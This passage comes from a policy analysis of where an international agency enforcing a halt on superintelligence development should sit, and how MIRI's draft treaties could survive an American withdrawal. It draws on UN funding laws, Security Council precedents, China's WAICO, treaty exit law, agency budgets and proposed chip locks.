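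The OPCW is not a specialized agency, so the 1990 law does not apply to it. The 1994 law is harder to interpret because Congress did not define "affiliated organization". Kontorovich, who wanted the United States to stop the payments, argued that the term must cover more than specialized agencies, because otherwise the 1994 law would have added nothing to the 1990 law. His evidence includes presidential reports to Congress that list the OPCW among UN-affiliated bodies, and the UN travel documents that its inspectors carry.

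In the Heritage Foundation's *Palestinian Push Hurts the Palestinian People and the U.N. Organizations They Join* (2018), Brett Schaefer considered the OPCW a less clear case than UNESCO. He thought its ties to the UN were even looser than those of the UN climate convention. After Palestine joined that convention in 2016, the Obama administration kept funding its secretariat, arguing that the convention was a treaty rather than an international organization.

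A lawyer could also argue that the OPCW never "granted" membership to any state, because a state joins automatically when it becomes a party to the convention. UNESCO's members, by contrast, voted to admit Palestine.

Washington does not appear to have published its legal reasoning, so its motive is uncertain. The ambiguous law probably gave it a choice, and it had a strong reason to keep paying. At a special meeting in June 2018, the month Palestine joined, OPCW members told the agency to start identifying who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The U.S. State Department (2019) said the United States had played a "key role" in securing the meeting. Cutting off the agency's funding then would have undermined a policy the United States had just won.

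More than 150 countries recognize Palestine, so a halt agency whose treaty was open to all states would probably have to deal with its application for membership. If the agency were a UN specialized agency and admitted Palestine, the 1990 law would require the United States to stop funding it, even if the president found its inspections useful. If it were a UN-related organization, the US government would have some room to interpret the 1994 law. Neither law would apply to an agency with no UN affiliation.

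The risk is real but limited, since Kontorovich found that by 2018 the 1990 law had cut off funding only to UNESCO, and Congress could exempt a halt agency when it approved the treaty. American law also forbids the government to share intelligence with the UN or its affiliates unless the president certifies to Congress that protections are in place, or waives that requirement. Both of MIRI's drafts rely on national intelligence to find secret data centres, so Congress would need to address this restriction too.

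### Subject, control or placement?

Whether a body or treaty is part of the UN system explains little about whether the United States has stayed in it. The World Bank and the IMF are UN specialized agencies, like the WHO and UNESCO, but the United States has stayed in them. It has also left IRENA and several arms treaties that had no institutional tie to the UN.

An organization's subject explains the January 2026 list better than whether it belongs to the UN. Many of the 66 bodies work on climate, development or gender, and the administration has pressed organizations it stayed in to drop the same subjects. In April 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized the IMF for its work on climate and social issues. Romero and Patrick found that the IMF's head mentioned climate once in her main spring speech of 2026, down from six times in 2024. But a focus on security did not prevent American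 withdrawal from the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty or the seven security bodies on the non-UN list.

An explanation based on US control over decisions fits more of the institutions that the United States has stayed in. It has the largest share of votes at the World Bank, which is based in Washington, and an outsized role in choosing the Bank's president. It also has a veto in the Security Council. von Borzyskowski and Vabulas similarly conclude that the United States is leaving smaller bodies where it has less influence and staying where it has institutional power.

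The Board of Peace, which Trump created to oversee the reconstruction of Gaza, is the most extreme example. Trump chairs it, and the United States has the only veto, according to Romero and Patrick. The Security Council authorized the board in November 2025, so the administration was willing to use the UN's authority for an institution it would run.

Control does not explain every case. The United States has no veto in the IAEA or the OPCW, but it values them because their inspections mostly restrain other countries. NATO decides by consensus, so the United States can block its decisions, but Trump has still suggested leaving because allies would not support the American war with Iran. Washington had as much control as Moscow over the arms treaties, and left when it thought the limits were hurting only the United States.

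The International Maritime Organization, another UN specialized agency, recently attempted something closer to what a halt would demand. Its members had prepared the first binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions from shipping. In October 2025 Trump threatened supporters of the plan with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and some countries that had backed it then abstained or voted for delay. The United States remained a member throughout and had no formal veto, but its threats stopped the limits.

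Of the three explanations, control therefore best predicts whether Washington will stay in an organization, and placement is the worst predictor. Control is less useful for predicting whether the United States will accept a costly limit on its own industry. The arms treaties are a better guide to that, and they suggest that American support for a halt would depend heavily on whether Washington believed China was obeying the same limit.

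## What would a halt agency lose by standing outside the UN?

A halt agency outside the UN would lose a formal channel to the Security Council, the only body that can impose duties on countries that never signed the treaty. This loss is modest, because any UN member can report a violation to the Council, and because the United States, China and Russia can veto action against themselves whether or not the agency is part of the UN. Losing the consent of other countries could matter more, because many developing countries want AI rules made where each of them has a vote. China publicly agrees but is more flexible in practice, having founded an AI organization outside the UN in July 2026.

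### Duties for countries that never sign

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so the ISIA draft, published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, deals with outsiders by placing duties on its own members. Members would deny non-members the chips needed for dangerous AI, and would have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop dangerous projects in those countries. But a country that never joined would break no treaty by building superintelligence, just as India, Pakistan and Israel broke none when they built nuclear weapons without having signed the NPT.

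The Security Council can close that gap under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It must first determine that a situation threatens the peace (Article 39), and can then order measures such as trade embargoes (Article 41) or authorize military force (Article 42). UN members have agreed to carry out these decisions, which override their other treaties. The Council could therefore order a country outside the halt to close a data centre, or legalize an air strike that would otherwise be aggression.

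Most Chapter VII decisions concern a single country or conflict, but Resolution 1540 binds every state, and no parliament had to ratify it. The Security Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, after the exposure of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist whose network sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The resolution requires states to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors such as terrorists, to guard dangerous materials, and to control exports.

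A resolution on AI similar to Resolution 1540 could oblige every state to forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Resolution 1540 defines non-state actors as people or groups acting without a state's lawful authority. Although the main AI developers are private companies, the same wording would let a government exempt its own laboratory from the ban by licensing it. Resolution 1540 was also easy for the permanent members to support because it left their own arsenals alone, whereas a halt would have to restrict the permanent members themselves.

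Enforcement of Resolution 1540 is light. A Security Council committee collects reports from governments and arranges help for those that ask, but it has no inspectors and cannot punish anybody. The committee has at least lasted, and the Council unanimously renewed it for ten years in November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. At a briefing on the committee's work in March 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called non-proliferation "a global challenge", according to Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026).

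### The veto and the Syrian inquiry

Before the Council could do anything similar for AI, it would have to agree that AI threatens the peace. France made part of that case at the Council's September 2026 meeting, arguing that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation. This argument supports rules against misuse more directly than a ban on training, because a forbidden training run might not have harmed anybody yet.

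The veto would then protect the countries with the most AI, and could protect their allies too. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Two weeks later the Security Council made the plan binding and warned that it would impose Chapter VII measures if Syria did not comply.

Chemical attacks in Syria continued. An OPCW team could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but it had no mandate to say who had used them. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint UN and OPCW inquiry to identify those responsible. By October 2016 the inquiry had blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for one mustard gas attack. When other Council members proposed sanctions on Syria in February 2017, Russia and China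 vetoed them.

The inquiry was due to report that October on another sarin attack, which had killed more than eighty people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. On 24 October, Russia vetoed the renewal of the inquiry's mandate. Two days later, the inquiry blamed the Syrian government for the attack. Russia vetoed two further attempts to extend the mandate in November, and the inquiry closed.

The investigation survived only because the OPCW could take it over. The OPCW is outside the Security Council's control, and its members vote without a veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to give it the task of identifying attackers. In April 2020 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks, and a year later members suspended Syria's voting rights in the organization. This was a mild penalty for gassing civilians, and the Security Council never imposed the measures it had threatened.

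In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea. Within seven months, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team outside the UN. A halt agency that depended on the UN Security Council for its mandate could lose its inspectors in the same way. Under the ISIA draft, a majority of the agency's own council could continue an investigation of a permanent member.

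The Council is more useful against countries without a powerful protector. The IAEA's board reported Iran to it in February 2006, and all fifteen Council members voted for sanctions that December. The Council might also agree to act against a smaller state that was hiding a large data centre.

### Reporting violations from outside

The IAEA has a formal duty to report violations to the UN Security Council, but a halt agency could manage without one. Article 35 of the UN Charter lets any UN member bring a dangerous situation to the Council's attention. If the agency's inspectors found a forbidden training run, one of its member states could forward the evidence the same day. No permanent member could veto a discussion, because adding an item to the agenda is a procedural decision that needs only nine votes. In December 2014 the Council used this rule to take up human rights in North Korea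 over Chinese and Russian objections.

The halt treaty could also contain its own reporting clause. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW's executive council to bring especially grave and urgent cases directly to the General Assembly and the Security Council. MIRI's drafts could include the same provision without making their agencies part of the UN.

An agreement can start outside the UN and still get the Security Council's backing. American and Russian negotiators settled the 2013 plan for Syria between themselves in Geneva before the Council endorsed it. The United States and China could likewise agree on a halt and then ask the Council to impose it on everybody else. They would need nine votes, and Russia, France and the United Kingdom could each veto it, so those three would probably want something in return.

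An agency outside the UN would still lose the automatic report, which spares any single member from having to accuse a powerful neighbour. It would also have to secure legal immunity for its inspectors in its own treaty, whereas UN officials already have immunity in most countries. Governments that had not joined might dismiss its findings as the opinion of a club.

### Why developing countries want a vote

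That last problem could be serious for the coalition draft, whose council has only two members. Developing countries form a large majority in the General Assembly, where each has one vote, but outside the UN they have mostly had no vote. In 2024 the UN's AI advisory body found that 118 countries, overwhelmingly developing ones, belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026).

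The same body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, argues that rules must cover the whole world to prevent arms races and a race to the bottom on safety. It dismisses as an illusion the idea that any one state or group of states could, or should, control the technology. The summary by the co-chairs of the UN dialogue on AI also presents universal membership as the UN's distinctive strength. UN bodies have an obvious interest in recommending the UN, but a halt would need worldwide coverage, since a single uncontrolled developer could defeat it.

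Many developing countries also worry more about getting too little AI than too much. In July 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution in the General Assembly on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Mills reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, has estimated that researchers and developers in all of Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 AI processors. A government in that position might see a halt as a way for rich countries to keep others from catching up.

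The NPT gives other countries a reason to distrust a halt agency run by a council of two. The treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, and more than fifty years later those five together still have thousands of warheads. India refused to sign because it considered the bargain discriminatory. A halt would be fairer in one respect, because nobody could build superintelligence and the countries without advanced laboratories would give up the least. But a council of two would again let the countries furthest ahead decide for the rest. India made a similar complaint about Security Council Resolution 1540 in 2004, when it objected to fifteen states legislating for the whole world.

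Most of these countries have too few chips to threaten a halt today. Some will matter sooner, such as Malaysia, which has a fast-growing cluster of data centres near Singapore. Any country that stayed out could also host a company that wanted to escape the rules.

But a treaty can still fail when every country has a vote. In July 2017, 122 countries adopted a ban on nuclear weapons at a UN conference called by the General Assembly. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks, and none has joined the treaty. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told a UN summit on AI in July 2026 that agreement among 193 members was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

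An agency can have wide membership without being a UN body. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, as many as the UN has members. The ISIA draft would give every party a vote in its conference, which would address much of the developing countries' complaint from outside the UN. The coalition draft would not address it even if the UN housed and staffed the agency.

### What China has said and what it has built

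China has consistently stated a preference for governing AI through the UN. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In December 2024 its ambassador Fu Cong told the Security Council that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). In April 2026 another envoy, Li Song, called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, as Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026) reported. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

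Three months after Li's speech, China created a separate organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The 37 signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Iran and Malaysia, but no major Western democracy. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports a Chinese estimate that the signatories have nearly half the world's population. National population figures suggest about 40%.

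Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the agreement article by article. Its main provisions are:

| Subject | What the WAICO agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Tie to the UN | Promotes "convergence" with the UN's work on AI and cooperation with other organizations |
| Membership | Open to every state, with the council's approval |
| Decisions | A council of all members seeks consensus, then decides by two-thirds of those voting |
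| Scope | Civilian AI only |
| Functions | Training, shared research, matching suppliers with users, coordinating rules and technical standards |
| Money | Dues from members, plus approved gifts from governments, companies and individuals |
| Entry into force | Three ratifications |
| Exit | At least one year's notice |

WAICO is therefore a stand-alone treaty organization. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls it independent and says it follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but any organization can adopt those purposes. António Guterres attended the signing, which gave WAICO some of the UN's prestige without making it a UN body. The next day he told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation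 organization* (2026).

It would be a poor host for a halt. It has no inspectors, its scope excludes military AI, and much of its work is meant to spread the technology. Its voting rule gives China no veto. If 20 of the 29 members attended and voted, a two-thirds majority of 14 could outvote China. (Magliveras gives the number as 13, but two-thirds of 20 rounds up to 14.) China risks little by accepting this rule in an organization that it leads and that cannot inspect anybody, so the rule is weak evidence that China would accept majority votes on inspections of its own data centres.

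### Would a venue chosen for Washington lose Beijing?

American hostility to the UN gives the designers of a halt a reason to work outside it, but a treaty that suits Washington is useless if China stays out. The council in the coalition draft is close to what Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, told the Security Council he opposed. If China joined that council, it would have to explain to its new partners in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) why two countries should now decide for everybody. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) interprets WAICO as part of a strategy to win over developing countries and shape the rules with their support. China would damage that strategy if it appeared to abandon them.

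China could probably accept an agency outside the UN if the terms were good enough. A council of two would make it the formal equal of the United States and give it a veto, which it would not have under the ISIA draft. It has already agreed to an AI incident channel with Washington outside the UN. Chatham House notes that China wants AI to stay under human control and resists the idea of a self-training superintelligence beyond that control, although in China human control effectively means control by the Communist Party. Beijing may therefore find the purpose of a halt more appealing than the proposed council.

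Moving the agency into the UN to please China could lose American support. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, treat Chinese work on UN rules as a bid for technological advantage. An administration that shared their view would see a UN agency as favoring China. The compromise most likely to satisfy both governments is to negotiate an agreement between themselves and then have the Security Council endorse it in a resolution. China could then present the halt as part of the UN's work, and the United States would keep its veto over any later Council action.

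China may object more to the terms of a halt than to the agency's place outside the UN. When the first Trump administration pressed China to join nuclear arms talks with Russia in 2019 and 2020, it refused because its arsenal was far smaller than theirs. China is also far behind the United States in AI hardware, so it could demand that the United States shut down more chips first, or refuse any deal that preserved the American lead. It could make either demand whether or not the agency was part of the UN.

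## How could a treaty make an American exit harder or less damaging?

A treaty could protect the agency's budget from an American exit fairly cheaply, mainly with a reserve fund. Protecting the halt would be much harder, because legal barriers have rarely stopped a president from leaving a treaty. The barriers most likely to work would give China or a third country physical control over American AI chips, which the United States has strong reasons to refuse.

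### Presidents can leave alone

The US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to join a treaty but contains no rule for leaving one. In the nineteenth century presidents usually left treaties with the approval of Congress or the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). In 1899 William McKinley's administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without seeking approval from either, and over the following century it became normal for presidents to act alone.

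After Jimmy Carter gave notice to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, several members of Congress sued him for not asking them first. In 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether he needed their approval. Four justices thought politicians, not judges, should settle the dispute. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought the Court should wait until Congress had formally opposed the president. Lower courts have since dismissed similar cases.

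Powell's reasoning implies that a president would have a weaker legal case for leaving a treaty if a law forbade it, and many legal scholars agree. According to Lawfare, the 2018 Restatement, an influential summary of American foreign relations law, accepts that presidents may leave treaties when Congress has set no limit. In 2019 Congress set a mild limit by requiring 120 days' notice before the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, but Trump ignored the requirement in 2020. The Justice Department defended him with a new claim that the president alone decides whether to leave a treaty and Congress cannot restrict that decision. Congress took no formal action in response.

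Congress went further for NATO in 2023. Section 1250A of its annual defence act forbids the president to suspend or leave the North Atlantic Treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and bars spending on a withdrawal. It is the first American law to forbid a president to leave a treaty unilaterally. Marco Rubio, now Trump's Secretary of State, was one of its two lead sponsors. Trump said in April 2026 that he was "absolutely" considering leaving the alliance, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). He has not tried to, so the law is untested.

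It may be hard to find anyone who could enforce the law on NATO withdrawal in court, because American judges hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury of their own. An early version of the law set out a way for the Senate or the House to sue as a body, but Congress dropped that provision. PISM, a Polish research institute, considers the law's protection incomplete in *The potential US withdrawal from NATO under American law*. In September 2026, a Democrat and a Republican introduced a bill that would add to this protection. The NATO Shield Act, which is not law, would end any withdrawal action after thirty days unless Congress approved it (Raufoglu 2026, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*).

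The Senate could demand a similar rule when it approves a halt treaty. The rule would need to include the right to sue. If superintelligence endangers everyone, a judge could otherwise call the danger a grievance shared by the whole public, which gives no individual the right to sue.

### A ban that outlives the treaty

Congress could also put the halt into ordinary American law. In 1998 it passed a similar act to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. A president who leaves a treaty does not repeal the laws that Congress passed alongside it. The Congressional Research Service says, for example, that the many American laws that mention NATO would stay in force after an exit until Congress changed them.

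If Congress made it a crime to train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, it would remain a crime after the president left the treaty. The president could tell prosecutors to ignore it. But companies might still hesitate, because federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, and the next administration might enforce the law. The ban would have to be independent of treaty membership, or leaving the treaty would end it too.

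This is probably the best legal safeguard available, and it needs no consent from China, but it is politically weak. Once the United States had left, China would have little reason to keep its promises, and Congress would be under heavy pressure to free American companies too. Many members would also object from the start to a law that bound the United States when no other country was bound.

### The WHO's unpaid exit fee

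A treaty can also discourage an exit by charging for it, and the United States agreed to such a charge when it joined the WHO. Health Policy Watch's *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* explains that the WHO's founders deliberately left a withdrawal clause out of its constitution because they wanted every country to belong. Congress wanted a way out, so in 1948 it reserved the right for the United States to leave with one year's notice, provided that the country met its financial obligations in full for the organization's "current fiscal year". The other members accepted this unanimously, and no other country has the same right. The chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had explained that the payment would keep an exit from suddenly disrupting the WHO's finances.

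The United States gave notice of its withdrawal from the World Health Organization on 22 January 2025 and stopped paying. HHS's *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health* (2026) declared the exit complete exactly a year later. The State Department had already announced that the country would pay nothing before leaving, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*.

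Cullinan (2026), in *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO*, put the unpaid US dues to the WHO for 2024 and 2025 at $260.6 million, and later reports put them closer to $280 million. Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* gives at least $133 million, about half as much, probably because the WHO bills its larger members half in dollars and half in Swiss francs and this figure counts only one of the halves.

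The legal dispute is over whether payment is a condition of leaving or just a debt that the United States still owes. Just Security argues that it is a condition and that the United States therefore has not legally left. It is also unclear whether dues for the "current" year are those for the year of the notice or the year of the exit. The WHO's director-general put both questions to the members.

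In May 2026, WHO member states meeting in committee agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the dues remained unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*. Gian Luca Burci, the WHO's former legal counsel, told the news site that the organization has not accepted the withdrawal, because the United States has not met the terms it set itself in 1948. He said the WHO still counts the country as a member until it pays.

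This has harmed Washington very little. It may lose a vote in an assembly it no longer attends, and its debt grows on paper. Lacking a right to withdraw does not stop a country from leaving either. Argentina never reserved a right to leave WHO but announced its exit in 2025 anyway. WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture* reports that members took note and decided that no further action was desirable for now.

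But refusing to recognize an exit can make it easier for a country to come back. Seven Soviet-bloc countries declared that they had left the WHO in 1949 and 1950. The WHO listed them as inactive members and, when they wanted to return a few years later, let them rejoin without a new application and pay only a fraction of their missed dues. A halt agency could do the same for the United States.

A later president might also be able to rejoin a halt treaty without winning 67 Senate votes again. Galbraith argues on Verfassungsblog that a president could rejoin the climate convention this way, by relying on the Senate's consent from 1992, although nobody has tested this.

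A tie to the UN makes no difference to most of these rules. Congress set conditions on leaving both the WHO, which is a UN agency, and NATO, which is not. The treaty with Taiwan that Carter ended created no agency. The funding laws on Palestinian membership do depend on a UN connection, but they govern payment, not withdrawal.

### The exit clause in MIRI's drafts

MIRI's two drafts have almost the same exit clause. Like many arms treaties, they let a country leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests, and each country judges this for itself. But leaving would be far more demanding than under any existing treaty:

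1. The country gives the agency 12 months' notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days.
2. During those months it helps inspectors confirm that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves.
3. It moves every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, and its equipment for making advanced chips, out of its territory to a place the agency or its council approves. Otherwise it permanently disables them.
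4. After leaving, it remains exposed to sanctions and to Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

The clause responds to the case of North Korea, which left the NPT in 2003, kept its nuclear facilities and tested a bomb three years later. Under the drafts, a country would have to give up its means of building superintelligence before it was free to build it. The annotations published with If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal provisions the drafters could readily find, and that UN sanctions did not make North Korea stop.

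The United States seems very unlikely to comply with this clause. Epoch AI's estimates imply an American stock of roughly 30 million H100 equivalents. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, these would cost more than $900 billion, though newer chips do the same work for less. Scher and colleagues note that the government must compensate owners when it takes private property for public use, so Washington would probably have to pay for whatever it removed or destroyed. A president who wanted to leave in order to build better AI would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars getting rid of the hardware needed to build it. The governments most likely to obey the clause would be those leaving for other reasons, which pose the least danger.

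The other parties could not enforce it either. Bombing American data centres would risk nuclear war, and a chip embargo would leave existing chips running for years.

Requiring notice before withdrawal is more realistic. The United States waited a year before declaring its exit from the WHO complete, and it gave six months' notice before leaving the INF and Open Skies treaties. A year's notice would give other governments time to stop chip shipments and look for other funding. But the United States stopped paying the WHO immediately and sent no delegation to its assembly four months later. A halt agency should expect its inspectors to lose access to American sites well before the year is over.

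The clause also repeats the ambiguity of 1948, because it obliges a departing country to disable its chips but does not specify what happens if the country refuses. The exit might take effect anyway, or the country might remain a party in breach of the treaty. The drafters could fix this by making withdrawal effective only when the agency certifies that the chips are disabled. If the United States refused, it would still be legally bound by the halt, including its promise not to treat other parties' Protective Actions as aggression. As at the WHO, this would have little practical effect.

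### An agency with a $1 billion budget

Neither draft specifies a budget, so suppose the agency costs $1 billion a year. Under the ISIA draft, all parties pay on a scale derived from the UN's, within a minimum and a maximum that the council sets. If every UN member joined and the council did not adjust the shares, the United States would owe $220 million (22%) and China $200 million (20%), based on the rates that Legis1 reports for the UN's regular budget.

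Under the coalition draft, only Executive Council members pay, and they choose how to divide the bill. An equal split between the United States and China is an assumption, but a natural one because they have equal votes.

| | ISIA draft, UN shares | Coalition draft, equal split |
|---|---|---|
| American dues | $220 million | $500 million |
| Income if the United States stops paying | $780 million | $500 million |
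| What it would take to fill the gap | Every other member pays 28% more | China pays twice as much |

A different split could make the coalition even more fragile. If the two countries paid in proportion to the AI computing power they have added since 2022, the United States would pay about 88%.

The damage also depends on whether the United States leaves or only stops paying. If it leaves, the agency no longer has to inspect American data centres, which hold most of the world's AI chips. Those sites would probably take up more than 22% of the ISIA's spending, so it could have more money for each remaining site after an American exit. If the United States stays but does not pay, the agency has $220 million less to do the same work. A member in arrears may therefore be worse for the budget than a former member, but it is much better for the halt as long as it still admits inspectors.

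### Who could make decisions afterwards

The ISIA could keep working under its existing rules if the United States left. Its council would shrink from fifteen members to fourteen, above the ten it needs for a quorum. Eight votes would still pass an ordinary decision if everybody attended, and ten would still appoint a Director-General. The draft has no procedure for filling the American seat, but the council would not need one. The agency's staff review training runs, so a Japanese or French company could still get a medium-sized run approved.

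An American exit would damage the coalition much more, because China would be the only member left on its council. Consensus would then require only China's agreement, so China could appoint the Director-General, order inspections in other countries and refuse them at home. It could also rewrite the agreement, since amendments need only the council's consent. America's allies would be unlikely to stay.

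Medium-sized training runs would also stop almost everywhere in the coalition, because they need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The technical body could exempt some projects, such as medical technology, if China did not object. This is a fairly safe way for a halt to fail, because it permits too little training rather than too much. But members would lose one of the benefits that had persuaded them to join, and China alone could decide when to restore it.

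China could rescue the arrangement by admitting new council members, such as Japan, India or the European Union's largest countries, but it might have to wait a year. The United States would keep its seat and veto during the notice period, so it could block new members, cuts in chip production and any other preparation for its departure.

A better draft would suspend a country's veto when it gave notice of withdrawal, name the countries that would take its place, and accept inspectors from any two council members. These changes would require almost no extra resources. Washington might still refuse them, because a coalition that can easily continue without the United States has less reason to make concessions to keep it. American negotiators would also worry about losing their veto over inspections while their data centres were still open to inspectors.

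### Reserves and a lower American share

The financial safeguards are the most practical. Under the ISIA draft, a reserve equal to two years of American dues would be $440 million. If members built it up over four years, each would pay 11% more per year, and the United States would contribute about $97 million of the total. The coalition would need $1 billion, a full year's budget, for the same protection.

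A reserve could cover missing US dues only temporarily. The United States paid UNESCO no dues for almost twelve years, and no agency could save enough to cover a gap that long. But two years should be long enough to raise other members' dues and retrain or dismiss staff without pulling inspectors out of data centres at short notice. Washington might object to paying the largest share of a reserve meant to cover its own departure, and Congress might treat a large unspent balance as a reason to cut its next payment.

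The WHO's experience also suggests collecting any exit fee in advance. The 1948 condition made payment due as the United States was leaving, when it had the least reason to pay. A halt treaty could require each country to deposit a year's dues when it joined, and to forfeit the deposit if it left without meeting the exit conditions. That would cost the United States another $220 million at the start. Losing the deposit would not deter a government that expected to gain trillions of dollars from superintelligence, but the agency would at least keep the money.

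A lower ceiling on any one member's share of the budget would reduce the damage from a default. With a ceiling of 10%, an American default would cost the agency $100 million a year instead of $220 million. The US government would probably welcome this, since Congress has repeatedly pushed for lower American shares. The ceiling should also be no higher than the share Congress is willing to pay, or arrears will build up, as they have under its cap on peacekeeping payments.

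But the ceiling is a bad bargain for everybody else. It would apply to China too, so the remaining members would have to pay $800 million a year instead of $580 million. Without a ceiling, they would pay about $744 million if the United States defaulted and they helped fill the gap. They would therefore be paying more every year to avoid a smaller increase that might never come. A reserve would protect them for less money. Some American officials might dislike the ceiling as well, because a country that pays less has less leverage when it threatens to stop.

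The coalition draft cannot cap a country's share of the budget below 50%, because two countries have to pay all of it. A lower cap would require more contributors, and they would want votes.

### Chips that need foreign permission

Money would keep the agency running after an American exit, but only control of the chips could keep the halt in force. The annotations to both drafts mention hardware locks. Manufacturers would build each new AI chip to run only with a current licence approved by several governments. If the United States left, the other governments would stop approving its licences, and American chips would shut down as their existing licences expired. The annotations also suggest "mutual killswitches" that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's data centres.

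The rules for using a lock matter as much as the technology. The coalition draft allows for equipment that would let its council disable chips remotely. But council decisions need consensus, so the United States could veto the shutdown of its own chips throughout the notice year and remove the equipment in that time. A licence avoids this problem because it expires unless China agrees to renew it. A licence is also safer than a kill switch if somebody makes a mistake, because a new licence can restart the chips.

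These locks do not yet exist in a form that governments could trust. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years to develop secure ones, with weaker versions available within months. They think engineers could add them to existing chips in another one to two years if the agency had already located the chips.

Even the two-to-five-year estimate may be too optimistic for an American exit, because it assumes a government that tries to break the locks secretly and fears being caught. A United States that had openly left the treaty would have no such fear. It would have the chips, and it could order the American companies that designed most of them to help remove the locks. A lock might therefore delay an American breakout by months or years without preventing it.

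Chip locks would create a permanent weakness in infrastructure that banks, hospitals and armies increasingly use. A software fault or a stolen key could shut down permitted AI services across a whole country. China could also refuse to renew American licences during a crisis over Taiwan, and many in Washington would consider that reason enough to reject the idea. The argument in its favour is that the United States could likewise stop Chinese chips if China left, provided that Huawei's chips had the same locks and inspectors could check them.

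### Equipment in other countries

The annotations' other proposal is to move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could seize or destroy it if the owner's country left the treaty. This needs no new technology. If American companies ran their largest permitted clusters in Canada or Switzerland, for example, a president could not use those chips for a forbidden run without the host's cooperation.

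The hosts would need a great deal of electricity and years of construction, and the United States would lose jobs, tax revenue and control over sensitive data. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would almost certainly insist on keeping their own clusters at home. A host would also have to resist American pressure when it had to act. Canada sends most of its exports to the United States, so its promise to seize American chips might not be very credible.

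A treaty could more easily limit what the United States builds in future than move what it already has. Under the coalition draft, the council must approve any transfer of chip-making equipment by consensus, based partly on the risk that the receiving country will withdraw. The council may also cap the world's annual production of AI chips so that no country can stockpile them before leaving. Scher and colleagues are stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips because chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer.

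China could use this rule to block new ASML machines for factories in Arizona. That would conflict with both American parties' goal of making more advanced chips at home. But the United States could block machines for China in return, which it already tries to do through export controls. Washington would probably find this rule the easiest of the physical safeguards to accept. It would also be one of the slowest to work, because the United States would still have its existing chips and factories after leaving.
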